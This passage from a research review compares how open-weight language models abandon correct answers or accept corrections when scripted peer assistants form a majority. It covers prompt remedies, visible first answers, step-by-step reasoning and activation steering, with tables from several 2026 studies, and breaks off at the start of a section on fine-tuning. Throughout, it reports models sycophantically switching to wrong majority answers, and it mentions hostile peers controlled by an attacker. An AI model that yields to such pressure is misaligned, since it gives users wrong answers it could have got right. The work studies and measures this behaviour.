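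The accuracy figures for Llama 3.1 70B show why a low conformity rate is a poor target. Weng and colleagues describe the Llama 3.1 models as markedly resistant to outside guidance, but the 70B model's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 73.7% when all six peers were wrong and fell to 45.4% when all six were right. In one task with only two possible answers, the model had to decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. It was right 57.7% of the time alone, 96.7% with wrong peers and 8.3% with right ones.

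On that task the model chose the opposite of whatever its peers chose, which is anticonformity in Willis's original sense. A long history of wrong answers cannot explain this, because both conditions have only one round. Since the model was not conforming, a prompt urging it to distrust its peers would not help and might make the anticonformity worse.

Differences between models also limit how far the original results generalize. Zhu and colleagues tested their methods only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Weng and colleagues tested theirs on five models that newer ones have since replaced. Small changes in wording also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues made the peers sound uncertain, conformity fell in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 but rose in Mistral and Qwen2. They also found that confident peers were more persuasive, while Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who said they were absolutely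 certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated their answer.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt may not suit every model. Qwen2 7B abandoned about 95% of its correct answers when shown a plain false majority, and it needs a prompt that makes it more skeptical of its peers. The Llama 3 models are already skeptical, and the researchers found it difficult to write a prompt that would make them more trusting.

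## The same prompts tested against wrong and right majorities

The researchers who proposed the first four prompts barely measured the harm those prompts do when the peers are right. In August 2026, Hussain and Nielbo tested each prompt against both a wrong majority and a right one, along with a fifth prompt they wrote to avoid that harm. On average, every prompt that reliably made models keep more correct answers also made them reject more valid corrections. Two months earlier, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) had reported a similar tradeoff in a different kind of conversation.

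### The 23-model test

Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 open-weight models from 19 families, with 14 to 70 billion parameters each. They used 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the exam that Zhu and colleagues had used, and 427 on graduate-level science from GPQA. They also used 4,326 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA.

Each model first answered every question alone. It was then shown four scripted assistants that all gave the same answer. This answer was wrong on questions the model had got right, to test its resistance, and right on the rest, to test its receptivity. The model had to reply immediately with a letter or a short phrase, so it could not work through the question first.

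The table shows the average results without any of the prompts. The last two columns cover only the questions on which Hussain and Nielbo compared the prompts, so they do not match the conformity rates exactly.

| Question set | Correct alone | Follows one wrong peer | Follows four wrong peers | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 75% | 11.2% | 22.8% | 74.9% | 59.6% |
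| GPQA | 36.9% | 36.5% | 54.8% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 9.4% | 42.5% | 71.0% | 17.8% | 94.3% |

When the models abandoned an answer, they switched to the one their peers had named 84% to 89% of the time, so they were following the group rather than answering at random. They followed it more readily on the harder sets, where they had less knowledge of their own to rely on. On all three sets they accepted right answers from peers more often than wrong ones, but on GPQA the difference was only about 15 percentage points.

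Individual models varied widely around these averages. Four wrong peers overturned 1.8% of Yi-1.5-34B-Chat's correct MMLU answers and 83.7% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat's. More accurate models conformed less, but the number of parameters a model uses for each word did not predict its conformity. The models as a group also conformed less in subjects they knew better.

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, and dropping a lucky guess doesn't show poor judgment. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up roughly 12% of the correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA. When they counted only answers that a model had already kept after one wrong peer disagreed, conformity fell to 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model that keeps an answer against one peer, for any reason, is more likely to keep it against four.

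### What each prompt gained and lost

Four of the five prompts add an instruction, and Devil's Advocate changes what the peers claim.

| Method | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four assistants names a different wrong answer |
| Question Distillation | "ignore how the other assistants framed their answers" |
| Empowered Persona | "do not defer to other assistants just because they agree with one another" |
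| Reflection | "reconsider the question carefully on its own merits" |
| Anchored Reconsideration | "change it only if you can identify a specific reason" |

Hussain and Nielbo wrote the Anchored Reconsideration prompt themselves, intending it to favor neither the majority nor the model's earlier answer. It instructs the model to decide on the merits of the question.

The other four methods differ from the versions that Zhu and colleagues and Weng and colleagues tested, because Hussain and Nielbo fitted every method into a single prompt and a single reply. Question Distillation keeps the list of peer answers and adds an instruction instead of summarizing the list. Reflection comes before the model has given any answer. Empowered Persona omits the reminder to stay open to correct answers, and the devil's advocate replaces one member of the majority instead of joining as an extra participant.

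The table gives the average change that each method produced, in percentage points.

| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
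| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |

Reflection raised resistance the most on every set. It was also the most consistent, lowering resistance in only two models on MMLU, two on GPQA and none on SimpleQA. On both multiple-choice sets, receptivity fell by nearly two points for each point that resistance rose. The 95% intervals for MMLU are 4.5 to 11.6 points for the gain in resistance and 11.6 to 19.1 points for the loss in receptivity, so the loss is very likely larger. The reflection instruction does not mention the other assistants, yet it weakened their influence more than the persona's explicit order not to defer to them.

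Devil's Advocate had no reliable benefit. Its average gain on MMLU could easily be zero, and it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU and in 12 on GPQA. But a dissenter who gave the correct answer lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU, which suggests that the dissenter's answer matters more than breaking the unanimity.

Anchored Reconsideration lost more than two points of receptivity on the multiple-choice sets for each point of resistance it gained, although it was designed to avoid that loss. It was perhaps bound to fail in this experiment, because the scripted assistants gave no reasons and the model had to answer immediately, without a chance to find a reason itself. A model that strictly obeyed the instruction would therefore never have switched to the peers' answer. The same prompt might work differently where peers explain their answers and the model can examine the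 explanations.

### How well the trade-off line holds

For each benchmark, Hussain and Nielbo used least squares to fit a straight line relating resistance to receptivity across six points, one for each of the five modified prompts and one for the unmodified prompt. The share of the variation in resistance that the line accounts for (R²) was 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA.

The published coordinates give slopes of about −0.48, −0.59 and −1.06, so one extra point of resistance corresponds to a loss of about 2.1 points of receptivity on MMLU, 1.7 on GPQA and 0.9 on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA figures are the least certain because the models rarely answered those questions correctly alone, which left only about 600 initially correct answers from all 23 models together for comparing the prompts.

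A signal detection analysis gives a similar result. At the average MMLU rates, Reflection raises the threshold for yielding from 0.21 to 0.55, while discrimination falls from 0.91 to 0.80. Discrimination also falls slightly with the other prompts, except for Question Distillation, where it stays about level at 0.94. These values are approximate because they treat 23 very different models as one average model. Still, they are consistent with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that instructions mainly moved the threshold for refusals.

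A high R² from six points is weaker evidence than it looks. If the six are treated as a sample of possible prompts, the usual 95% interval for the GPQA value runs from about 0.1 to nearly 1. All five prompts also push in the same direction, and none encourages a model to trust its peers more, so nobody knows whether such a prompt would fall on the same line. The results for individual models are more persuasive. When Hussain and Nielbo fitted a separate line for each model, it sloped downward for 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and for all 23 on the other two sets.

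They also conclude that no immediate-answer prompt rises above the line. But a least-squares line runs through the middle of its points, so some must lie above it, and on MMLU Question Distillation stands out. A line fitted to the other five points has an R² of 0.99, and Question Distillation sits 2.4 points of resistance above it. The same comparison puts it 1.6 points above on GPQA and 1.8 on SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo report no interval for this gap, which is small compared with the uncertainty about each method's effect. The gap hints that, for the same resistance to wrong majorities, some instructions may reduce a model's willingness to follow correct ones less than others do, even if all reduce it somewhat.

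The study used one wording for each method, so a method's position on the line may partly reflect that wording. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how far different phrasings of a single user's pushback moved the answers of leading commercial models. The ranking of ten of these models was similar across phrasings that asserted the opposite verdict (average correlation 0.82) and across phrasings that merely disputed the answer (0.88), but the correlation between the two kinds was −0.01. Instructions to resist persuasion may be similarly sensitive to wording.

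The design also lacks a placebo, an added instruction with no relevant content. Any sentence between the peers' answers and the model's reply might weaken the peers' influence. Huang and Zhang found something similar when they inserted a rationale into a model's own earlier answer. It made some models slightly less likely to give in to the user, but filler of the same length that claimed careful thought without giving an argument had much of the same effect. The reflection prompt may also work just by adding text, since a model that answers with one letter cannot write out any reconsideration. A placebo would help explain why the prompts work but would not change the measured loss of receptivity.

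The tests included no closed commercial models. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six such models, but without any remedies, so it is still unknown whether the same trade-off appears in them, and at what rate.

### When the model can see its first answer

Qu and colleagues tested four smaller models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets covering logic puzzles, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. Unlike in the 23-model test, each model's first answer stayed in the conversation when six scripted peers replied.

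The comparison also uses a different baseline, a mixed condition in which three peers give the right answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. Qu and colleagues compared this with conditions in which all six peers were wrong or all six were right. The table shows how often models made harmful and beneficial revisions when no peer had an authority label.

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed peers | Harmful revision, all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed peers | Beneficial revision, all right |
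|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Wrong peers raised the rate of harmful revisions by 47.3 percentage points overall, while right peers raised the rate of beneficial revisions by only 18.8. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. They caution that a model can make a harmful revision only on a question it first answered correctly, and a beneficial one only on a question it missed. The missed questions are probably harder, and peers who give no explanation may not help much with them.

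The baseline exaggerates the contrast further. Mixed peers already favor the right answer by three votes to one over any alternative, so moving to unanimously right peers adds only three votes for the right answer. Moving to unanimously wrong peers removes all three and adds five votes to one wrong option. This second change is much larger, so it should have a larger effect even on a model that treats both directions alike. The two revision rates are only 11.4 points apart under unanimous peers, and beneficial revision increased more than harmful revision in Mistral 7B.

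Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite, with models following right peers more often than wrong ones on all three question sets. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) likewise found that, on factual questions, models responded more to nudges toward the right answer than away from it. The asymmetry that Qu and colleagues measured may therefore depend on their smaller models, their baseline or the visible first answer.

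Their test of reflection does not depend on the baseline. After the model had answered in the presence of its peers, a third message asked it to "Reflect on the full conversation" and consider whether the peers should influence its decision. The model could then keep or change its answer. This procedure is closer to Weng and colleagues' original method than Hussain and Nielbo's single instruction is.

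Reflection cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peers were wrong, but it also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when they were right. The starting rates are slightly higher than those in the table because they include runs in which one peer had a label such as "team leader". Asking the models to reason step by step also reduced both kinds of revision when the peers were unanimous.

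The models gained 22.7 points and lost 19.3, a much better trade-off than in the 23-model test. Most of the effect still came from a higher threshold for changing answers, which rose from −0.21 to 0.33 at the average rates, while discrimination rose only from −0.29 to −0.21. Discrimination stayed negative because these models yielded to wrong peers more often than to right ones. A general reluctance to change answers does less harm when a model starts out yielding so readily to wrong peers.

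The reflection step was slightly selective. In the runs without authority labels, models returned to their first answer after 41.1% of harmful revisions under wrong peers and 27.7% of beneficial revisions under right peers. Qu and colleagues describe the step as a partial reset rather than a real check. Like Weng and colleagues, they did not test the extra message without peers.

Neither measure captures switches from one wrong answer to another. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the model switched to it in 56.8% of the cases where its own answer was already wrong, compared with 20.7% under mixed peers. These switches don't change the model's accuracy, but they replace differing mistakes with a shared one, which would be harder to outvote in a later vote among such models.

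### Why the two effects move together

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, gives a more exact version of Hussain and Nielbo's point that right and wrong peers look the same inside the exchange. A harmful revision always starts from a right answer, so any filter that blocks harmful revisions but allows beneficial ones must detect whether the original answer was right.

In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5 7B correctly explained that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. Three peers chose the reverse, and the model switched to their answer. A filter could have prevented this only by recognizing that the model's first explanation was correct.

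Hu measured how well models can recognize this, using their stated confidence, the probabilities they gave each answer and their internal activity. Each signal's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families. A classifier given the models' written reasons for revising scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

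Hu also tried to make models rely more on their own answers by shifting their internal activity in the direction associated with correct answers. Moderate shifts changed harmful and beneficial revisions by nearly the same amount. At the strongest setting, harmful revisions in Qwen2.5 3B fell by 63 points and beneficial ones by 30, but Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable effect. Hu does not consider the method a usable filter because it still blocks so many corrections. Even so, the tradeoff in Qwen between preventing harmful revisions and keeping beneficial ones was far better than Reflection's in the 23-model test.

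A filter can be perfect only if the model's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, but this limit does not imply that a prompt must lose two corrections for each answer it saves. Scores of 0.64 to 0.89 are well above chance, so a method that made better use of that confidence could still improve on these prompts.

A lack of distinguishing information cannot be the whole explanation either. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied pressure from one user instead of a group. Models received either a bare challenge, in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure, or a reference note supporting the right answer. The two messages are easy to tell apart, yet training and steering methods that made models resist the challenge often also made them less responsive to the note.

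The cause may partly lie inside the models. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 internal units most involved in giving in to pressure and the 50 most involved in accepting evidence. On one dataset, the two groups shared 32 to 45 units, depending on the model. The two behaviors also shifted the models' internal activity in similar directions. This overlap makes selective methods harder to find but does not rule them out. When Ma and colleagues removed the part the two directions shared, the number of steering settings that increased the use of evidence without increasing submission to pressure rose from 5 to 10 out of 36.

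Prompts have produced the same pattern on moral questions. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, models followed helpful and misleading nudges at nearly the same rate, and one of the tested prompts, called CIP in the paper, reduced both rates by nearly the same amount.

### When a prompt pays for itself

Neither Hussain and Nielbo nor Qu and colleagues calculated whether a prompt improves accuracy overall. The calculation below is new to this report and combines their published rates with assumptions about the peers.

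Let *a* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone. Let *w* be how often its peers unanimously contradict a correct answer with a wrong one, and *c* how often they unanimously correct a wrong answer. A prompt changes accuracy by:

> a × w × (resistance gained) − (1 − a) × c × (receptivity lost)

The prompt is worth using if this quantity is positive. For Reflection on MMLU, where *a* is near 0.75, that happens when *w* is more than about 0.65 times *c*. On GPQA, where *a* is 0.369, *w* must be more than about 3.3 times *c*.

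Reflection had almost the same effects on both sets, so the difference comes from the models' accuracy alone. On GPQA, the models have fewer correct answers to preserve and more mistakes to fix. For simplicity, the table covers only disagreements in which either the model or its unanimous peers are right. It shows the share of these in which the peers would have to be wrong for each prompt to break even. It omits Devil's Advocate, which had no reliable benefit.

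| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question Distillation | 53% | 58% | 22% |
| Empowered Persona | 68% | 57% | 54% |
| Reflection | 66% | 66% | 44% |
| Anchored Reconsideration | 69% | 71% | 52% |

The SimpleQA figure for Question Distillation means little, because both of its measured effects there could be zero.

Competent peers are unlikely to be wrong that often. Suppose that a model and its peers each answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that the peers always agree with one another, as copies of a single different model would. If both are right on 650 questions, each is right on 100 that the other gets wrong. Reflection would save about 8 of the model's correct answers but stop the peers from correcting about 15 of its wrong ones, a net loss of about 7 correct answers.

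When the peers and the model are equally accurate, as in this example, the peers are wrong in half of the disagreements where one side is right, however many mistakes the two share. That rate is too low for any of the four prompts to raise overall accuracy on MMLU or GPQA. Reflection would raise it on SimpleQA, and so would the version that Qu and colleagues tested, whose gains and losses balance when the peers are wrong in 46% of these disagreements. If the peers reach their answers independently, their unanimous answers are more reliable, which weakens the case for resisting them.

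If hostile peers never give a right answer, *c* is zero and the result reverses, because any gain in resistance is then worth having. Reflection would break even if an attacker took over the peers on about one in nine of the 1,000 questions and made them all name a wrong answer.

These thresholds assume that the effects measured with scripted peers carry over to real ones. The experiments showed the model a wrong majority on every question it could answer, whereas real peers tend to be wrong together on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from two companies all missed the same 6 of 46 GPQA questions. On such questions, a model that finds the right answer may be less confident in it, and a prompt may reduce its conformity by more or less than the average suggests.

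Real peers also tend to make plausible mistakes, whereas the 23-model test used a fixed rule to pick the wrong option on multiple-choice questions, regardless of how convincing it was. A developer could avoid both problems by testing the actual group on questions with known answers, with and without the prompt, and counting how many correct answers the prompt preserves and how many corrections it prevents.

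## Reasoning or committing to an answer before following the peers

Most prompts tested so far told models how to treat their peers but gave them no new evidence about the question. Developers can also change the procedure by making the model answer before it sees its peers' answers or letting it work through the question before its final answer. The table compares three easily confused versions, using the earlier planet question, where the right answer is B and four assistants have picked D.

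| Procedure | What the model has in front of it when it gives its final answer | What this could change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, with the answer kept in view | Its own earlier B and the four Ds | The model may stay with B because B is its own answer |
| Answer first, with the answer then hidden | The four Ds and at most a note that it has already answered | Probably little in the model, but the developer has an independent answer on record |
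| Reason with the peers already in the prompt | The four Ds and the model's own written steps | The steps may produce evidence for B, or the Ds may steer them toward D |

People remember an answer they have given, but a language model works only from its weights and the text in its input. Leaving the model's first answer out of the input, as the standard false-majority test does, is therefore almost the same as erasing it.

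Showing a model its own first answer adds no evidence if the model could produce the same answer again. It should therefore mainly make the model less likely to switch to the peers' answer, whether or not that answer is right. Reasoning first could help the model tell when the peers are right, but only if the written steps lead to the right answer more often than the model's immediate guess does.

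### Commitment in people

Deutsch and Gerard tested commitment in their version of Asch's line experiment by having some students write down their own judgment before they learned what the others had chosen. One group wrote on unsigned sheets that they later threw away, and another signed their sheets and handed them to the experimenter. A third group wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy that wipes clean when the user lifts its plastic cover, and erased each judgment at the end of the trial.

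The table gives the average number of times that students agreed with the wrong majority, out of 24 trials. Each figure comes from 11 to 13 students.

| What the student wrote first | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| A judgment on the erasable pad | Not tested | 3.9 |
| A judgment on an unsigned sheet | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| A judgment on a signed sheet | 2.5 | 1.4 |

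When students sat behind partitions, writing their first judgments on the pad cut these errors by about a third, and writing them on paper, signed or unsigned, cut the errors by about three-quarters. Deutsch and Gerard had expected the signed sheet to work better than the unsigned one. They suspected students with unsigned sheets still felt somebody might see what they had written, while students with the pad only had to stay consistent with themselves. They also thought the pad kept students from misremembering their first judgment after seeing the others'.

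In all three versions, the student's judgment stayed in view while the others' answers came in, so the experiment corresponds to the first row of the earlier table. Deutsch and Gerard counted only errors that matched the majority's, so their results don't show whether a student who had committed to a wrong line would have rejected a group that was right.

### Visible and hidden first answers in models

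Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, directly compared the effects of showing and hiding a model's first answer, though with one adviser instead of a majority. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second message then gave the answer of a fictitious language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Gemma's first answer either stayed in the conversation or was replaced with "xx".

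When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time when it was visible. Even when the second message gave no advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer averaged about 21 percentage points too high if the answer was visible, but was almost exactly right if it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible.

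The model did more than copy the earlier text. In a trivial task, picking the even number from a pair, it changed its own first answer only 8.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped that answer for the wrong number, the model changed it 74.5% of the time. The effect also depended on whose answer it was. When Kumaran and colleagues said that the first answer came from another model, Gemma departed from it about a third of the time, whether the answer was shown or hidden. Presenting a model's first answer as another assistant's opinion would therefore probably remove the protection.

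In this experiment, keeping the answer in view biased the model toward that answer, which partly offset its tendency to overreact to disagreement. With the answer hidden, a disagreeing adviser lowered the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, leaving it 30 points too low on average. With the answer in view, confidence was about 9 points too high. A model that already gives too little weight to disagreement would only become more stubborn if it could see its answer. The main analysis pools right and wrong first answers, so it does not show how many valid corrections the visible answer prevented.

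In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ran a similar comparison with a false majority. Four models completed factual statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and the model completed the statement again. In one version, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with the words "(answer submitted)". In another, the model had not answered before the peers spoke.

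The table shows how often each model adopted the peers' answer on questions it could answer correctly alone.

| Model | First answer in view | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

The first two conditions used the same questions and differed only in the text of the model's first turn, so any difference in conformity comes from seeing the answer. Seeing it reduced conformity in three of the models, most of all in Qwen3.5-4B, but increased it in Llama. Llama's test also had a different format, with the peers' statements presented as a message from the user. A model might treat such a message as a correction of its previous reply, which would explain the reversal, but Ni and Zou did not test this.

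Comparing the last two columns comes closest to separating the effect of giving an answer from the effect of seeing it. Two models conformed more when they had already answered, and the other two conformed less. The prompts also differed in wording and layout between these conditions, so Ni and Zou do not treat the comparison as a clean test of commitment. They had not planned any of these comparisons of conformity rates in advance, and they tested only peers who were wrong.

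Keeping a model's first answer visible is not enough on its own to prevent conformity. Qu and colleagues kept it in the conversation, and models still abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when faced with six wrong peers. They did not test hiding the first answer, so their results do not show whether keeping it visible reduced conformity.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of commitment when a model faces a majority. Ni and Zou isolate the effect of a visible answer, but only against wrong peers, and its effect on receptivity to a correct majority hasn't been measured. The most likely result is that most models become harder to sway and miss some valid corrections, though no one has counted how many.

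Soffer and colleagues also recommend, but did not test, having each model answer before seeing any peer's response and combining these first answers before discussion begins. This would protect the vote even if every model later gave in to its peers, but it would not correct mistakes that the models shared from the start.

Models that give in to their peers may still have some of the information needed to reach the right answer. Ni and Zou looked for the unstated middle step of each question, which is Spain in the Sagrada Familia example. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into words it is close to producing. With the first answer hidden, all four models still represented this step more strongly than an unrelated one when they gave the peers' answer.

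This does not mean that the models believed the right answer. But in the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the middle step restored the original answer in 41% and 19% of attempts, compared with 8% and 9% when an unrelated step was strengthened. Ni and Zou chose the strength that worked best after seeing the results, and the method did not work in Gemma or Llama. Still, a model that has the middle step available might reach the right answer if it could write that step out.

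### Reasoning with the peers in view

Soffer and colleagues found that asking models to explain their reasoning before answering reduced conformity from 13.3% to 6.7% across 12 models, though the test was one-sided.

Hussain and Nielbo tested reasoning against both right and wrong majorities, as the sixth method in their 23-model study. The prompt listed the four peers' answers, followed by an instruction to "work through the question yourself, step by step, before deciding". The model could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) and did not see its own first answer. Because long answers take a lot of compute to generate, they tested this method on only a sample of 300 MMLU questions per model.

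The results differed between subjects, which the averages don't show. Hussain and Nielbo classed 20 of the 57 MMLU subjects, including mathematics, physics, formal logic and accounting, as *derivable*, meaning a person can usually work out the answer from the question and general principles. The other 37, such as law, history and medicine, rely mainly on recall. The table gives the change from the immediate-answer condition in percentage points.

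| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, derivable subjects | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| MMLU, recall subjects | +0.9 | −1.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| GPQA | +4.7 | −10.0 |
| SimpleQA | +5.9 | −7.3 |

On derivable subjects, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In signal detection terms, discrimination rose from about 0.87 to 1.37, while the threshold stayed near 0.1. None of the immediate-answer prompts produced a comparable improvement. On recall subjects, neither the change in resistance nor the change in receptivity was distinguishable from zero.

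On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning increased resistance but reduced receptivity, as the other prompts did. By the break-even calculation used for those prompts, it would help overall only if the peers were wrong in more than about 68% of disagreements on GPQA and 55% on SimpleQA, counting only disagreements in which one side is right.

Hussain and Nielbo propose that reasoning helps when the model can use it to check an answer independently. A model that calculates the answer to a physics problem has evidence that does not come from its peers, so it can accept their answer when it matches the calculation and reject it when it does not. Reasoning cannot provide such evidence for an obscure date that the model never learned. Easier questions do not explain the pattern, because the models were less accurate on the derivable subjects (66.0%) than on the recall subjects (79.2%).

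GPQA fits this account less well. Many of its questions have derivable answers, and Hussain and Nielbo suggest that the models could rarely complete the derivations, citing their average accuracy of 36.9%. But the models gave those answers immediately, so the figure is weak evidence of what they could work out in 2,048 tokens. To support the explanation, the researchers would need to measure how often the models solved GPQA questions when they reasoned without peers.

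The same missing condition affects the main result. A model that reasons may correct a hasty mistake without the peers' help, and the correction would still count as receptivity if the peers also gave the right answer. Some of the 9.6-point gain could therefore come from better problem-solving rather than better use of the peers' answers. A developer would welcome the extra correct answers either way, but if the model did just as well when it reasoned alone, showing it the peers' answers would only add risk.

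Another weakness is that Hussain and Nielbo classified the subjects after seeing that reasoning helped on some question sets and not others. To check the classification, they had a rater who knew nothing about the study apply the written definition, and the rater agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects, differing only on astronomy. They also split each alphabetical list of subjects into alternating halves. In the two halves, reasoning raised resistance by 5.5 and 7.2 points more on derivable subjects than on the others, and receptivity by 11.6 and 10.7 points more.

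These checks make it unlikely that biased sorting or a few unusual subjects created the difference. But they use the same models and exam that the idea came from, and Hussain and Nielbo say that confirmation requires new models or new questions. The estimated gain in receptivity is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

### Reasoning before and after the peers

In Qu and colleagues' study, reasoning worked mainly by making models less willing to change their answers, even when their peers were right. It cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when all six peers were wrong, and beneficial revision from 52.7% to 32.5% when all six were right. At these rates, the threshold for switching rose from −0.21 to 0.40 and discrimination from −0.29 to −0.11. Reasoning did slightly better than reflection in the same study.

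The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Hussain and Nielbo | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23, with 14 to 70 billion parameters | 4, with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| First answer | Immediate | After reasoning |
| First answer and its reasoning kept in view | No | Yes |
| Reasoning after the peers appear | Up to 2,048 tokens | A short explanation |
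| Receptivity | Rose on derivable subjects, fell on GPQA and SimpleQA | Fell |

Smaller models may complete fewer derivations, which would fit Hussain and Nielbo's account. Qu and colleagues included logic puzzles that a model can solve by working through them, but they do not report the effect of reasoning separately for each dataset, so their results do not show whether reasoning did less harm on the puzzles.

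Qu and colleagues suspect that models correct fewer wrong answers after reasoning because the reasoning stays in view. A model that has written out an argument for a wrong answer can continue from it after the peers reply. When all the peers were right, models that started out wrong kept their original answer 27.4% of the time without reasoning and 50.3% with it. The share that switched to a different wrong answer barely changed, so nearly all of the drop in corrections came from models keeping their original answer.

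The timing of the reasoning also changes which questions count as initially wrong. Hussain and Nielbo started from mistakes in immediate answers, so reasoning gave the model its first chance to work the question out. Qu and colleagues started from mistakes that remained after the model had reasoned. A second attempt was less likely to fix these, and the model had already produced an argument for its wrong answer. This could lower the measured rate of beneficial revision even if the model judged its peers' answers just as well.

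These differences matter for Hussain and Nielbo's practical advice, which is to have a model derive the answer before it sees its peers' answers. Their own experiment tested reasoning after the peers' answers appeared. Peers cannot steer the derivation if the model reasons first, and Hussain and Nielbo cite earlier work showing that a suggested answer can steer a model's reasoning without appearing in the written steps. But in Qu and colleagues' experiment, the closest test of reasoning first, it came with far fewer corrections.

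A developer could try a compromise in which the model reasons alone, the system records its answer, and the model then reasons again with the peers' answers visible and its own earlier work hidden. To show which part of this procedure matters, an experiment would have to use the same models and questions throughout, independently vary when the model reasons and whether it can see its earlier work, and include a condition with reasoning but no peers.

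### Built-in reasoning and outside checks

Many recent models have learned to write out extended reasoning before every answer without being prompted to. Hussain and Nielbo turned this feature off for the immediate-answer tests wherever they could, but one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, always reasons. Four wrong peers overturned 5.1% of its correct answers on MMLU, 21.7% on GPQA and 57.6% on SimpleQA, compared with averages of 22.8%, 54.8% and 71.0% across all 23 models.

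It therefore conformed far less than average on the multiple-choice sets and only somewhat less on factual recall. This is consistent with the idea of an independent check, but one model is weak evidence. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat answered immediately and conformed even less on both multiple-choice sets, so low conformity does not require reasoning.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result, concluding from live debates on 724 hard MMLU questions that stronger reasoning amplifies conformity. Answering alone, Qwen3-8B with built-in reasoning was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, which did not use built-in reasoning. After one round of debate among five agents, the correlation between the agents was 0.983 for Qwen3-8B and 0.911 for Qwen2.5-7B.

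However, agents that are usually right also tend to agree, and the correlation does not show whether they converged on right or wrong answers. The two models also differ in more than their reasoning. Running Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, and counting harmful and beneficial revisions separately, would give a clearer picture of reasoning's effect.

When a model cannot derive the answer itself, it might be able to check the answer with a search engine or a calculator. Hussain and Nielbo predict that such tools would improve both resistance and receptivity, even on questions where reasoning fails, though they did not test this. Qu and colleagues similarly recommend that systems check peers' answers against evidence before accepting them.

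However, the tool's errors would have to be independent of the peers' errors. If a search returned the same faulty web page the peers had relied on, it would add no evidence and could make the model more confident in the error.

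## Fine-tuning on examples of resisting and accepting

The effects of fine-tuning persist across prompts, so it could teach a model either to weigh what others say against its own knowledge or to ignore them. The result depends largely on whether the training examples include other speakers who are right. Nearly all the studies so far expose the model to one user or one other model, so they offer only indirect evidence about majorities.

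### What the examples reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model more likely to produce the example answers in its training data. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes one more likely relative to the other. The table shows two invented pairs, one in which the peers are wrong and one in which they are right.

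| | Wrong peers | Right peers |
|---|---|---|
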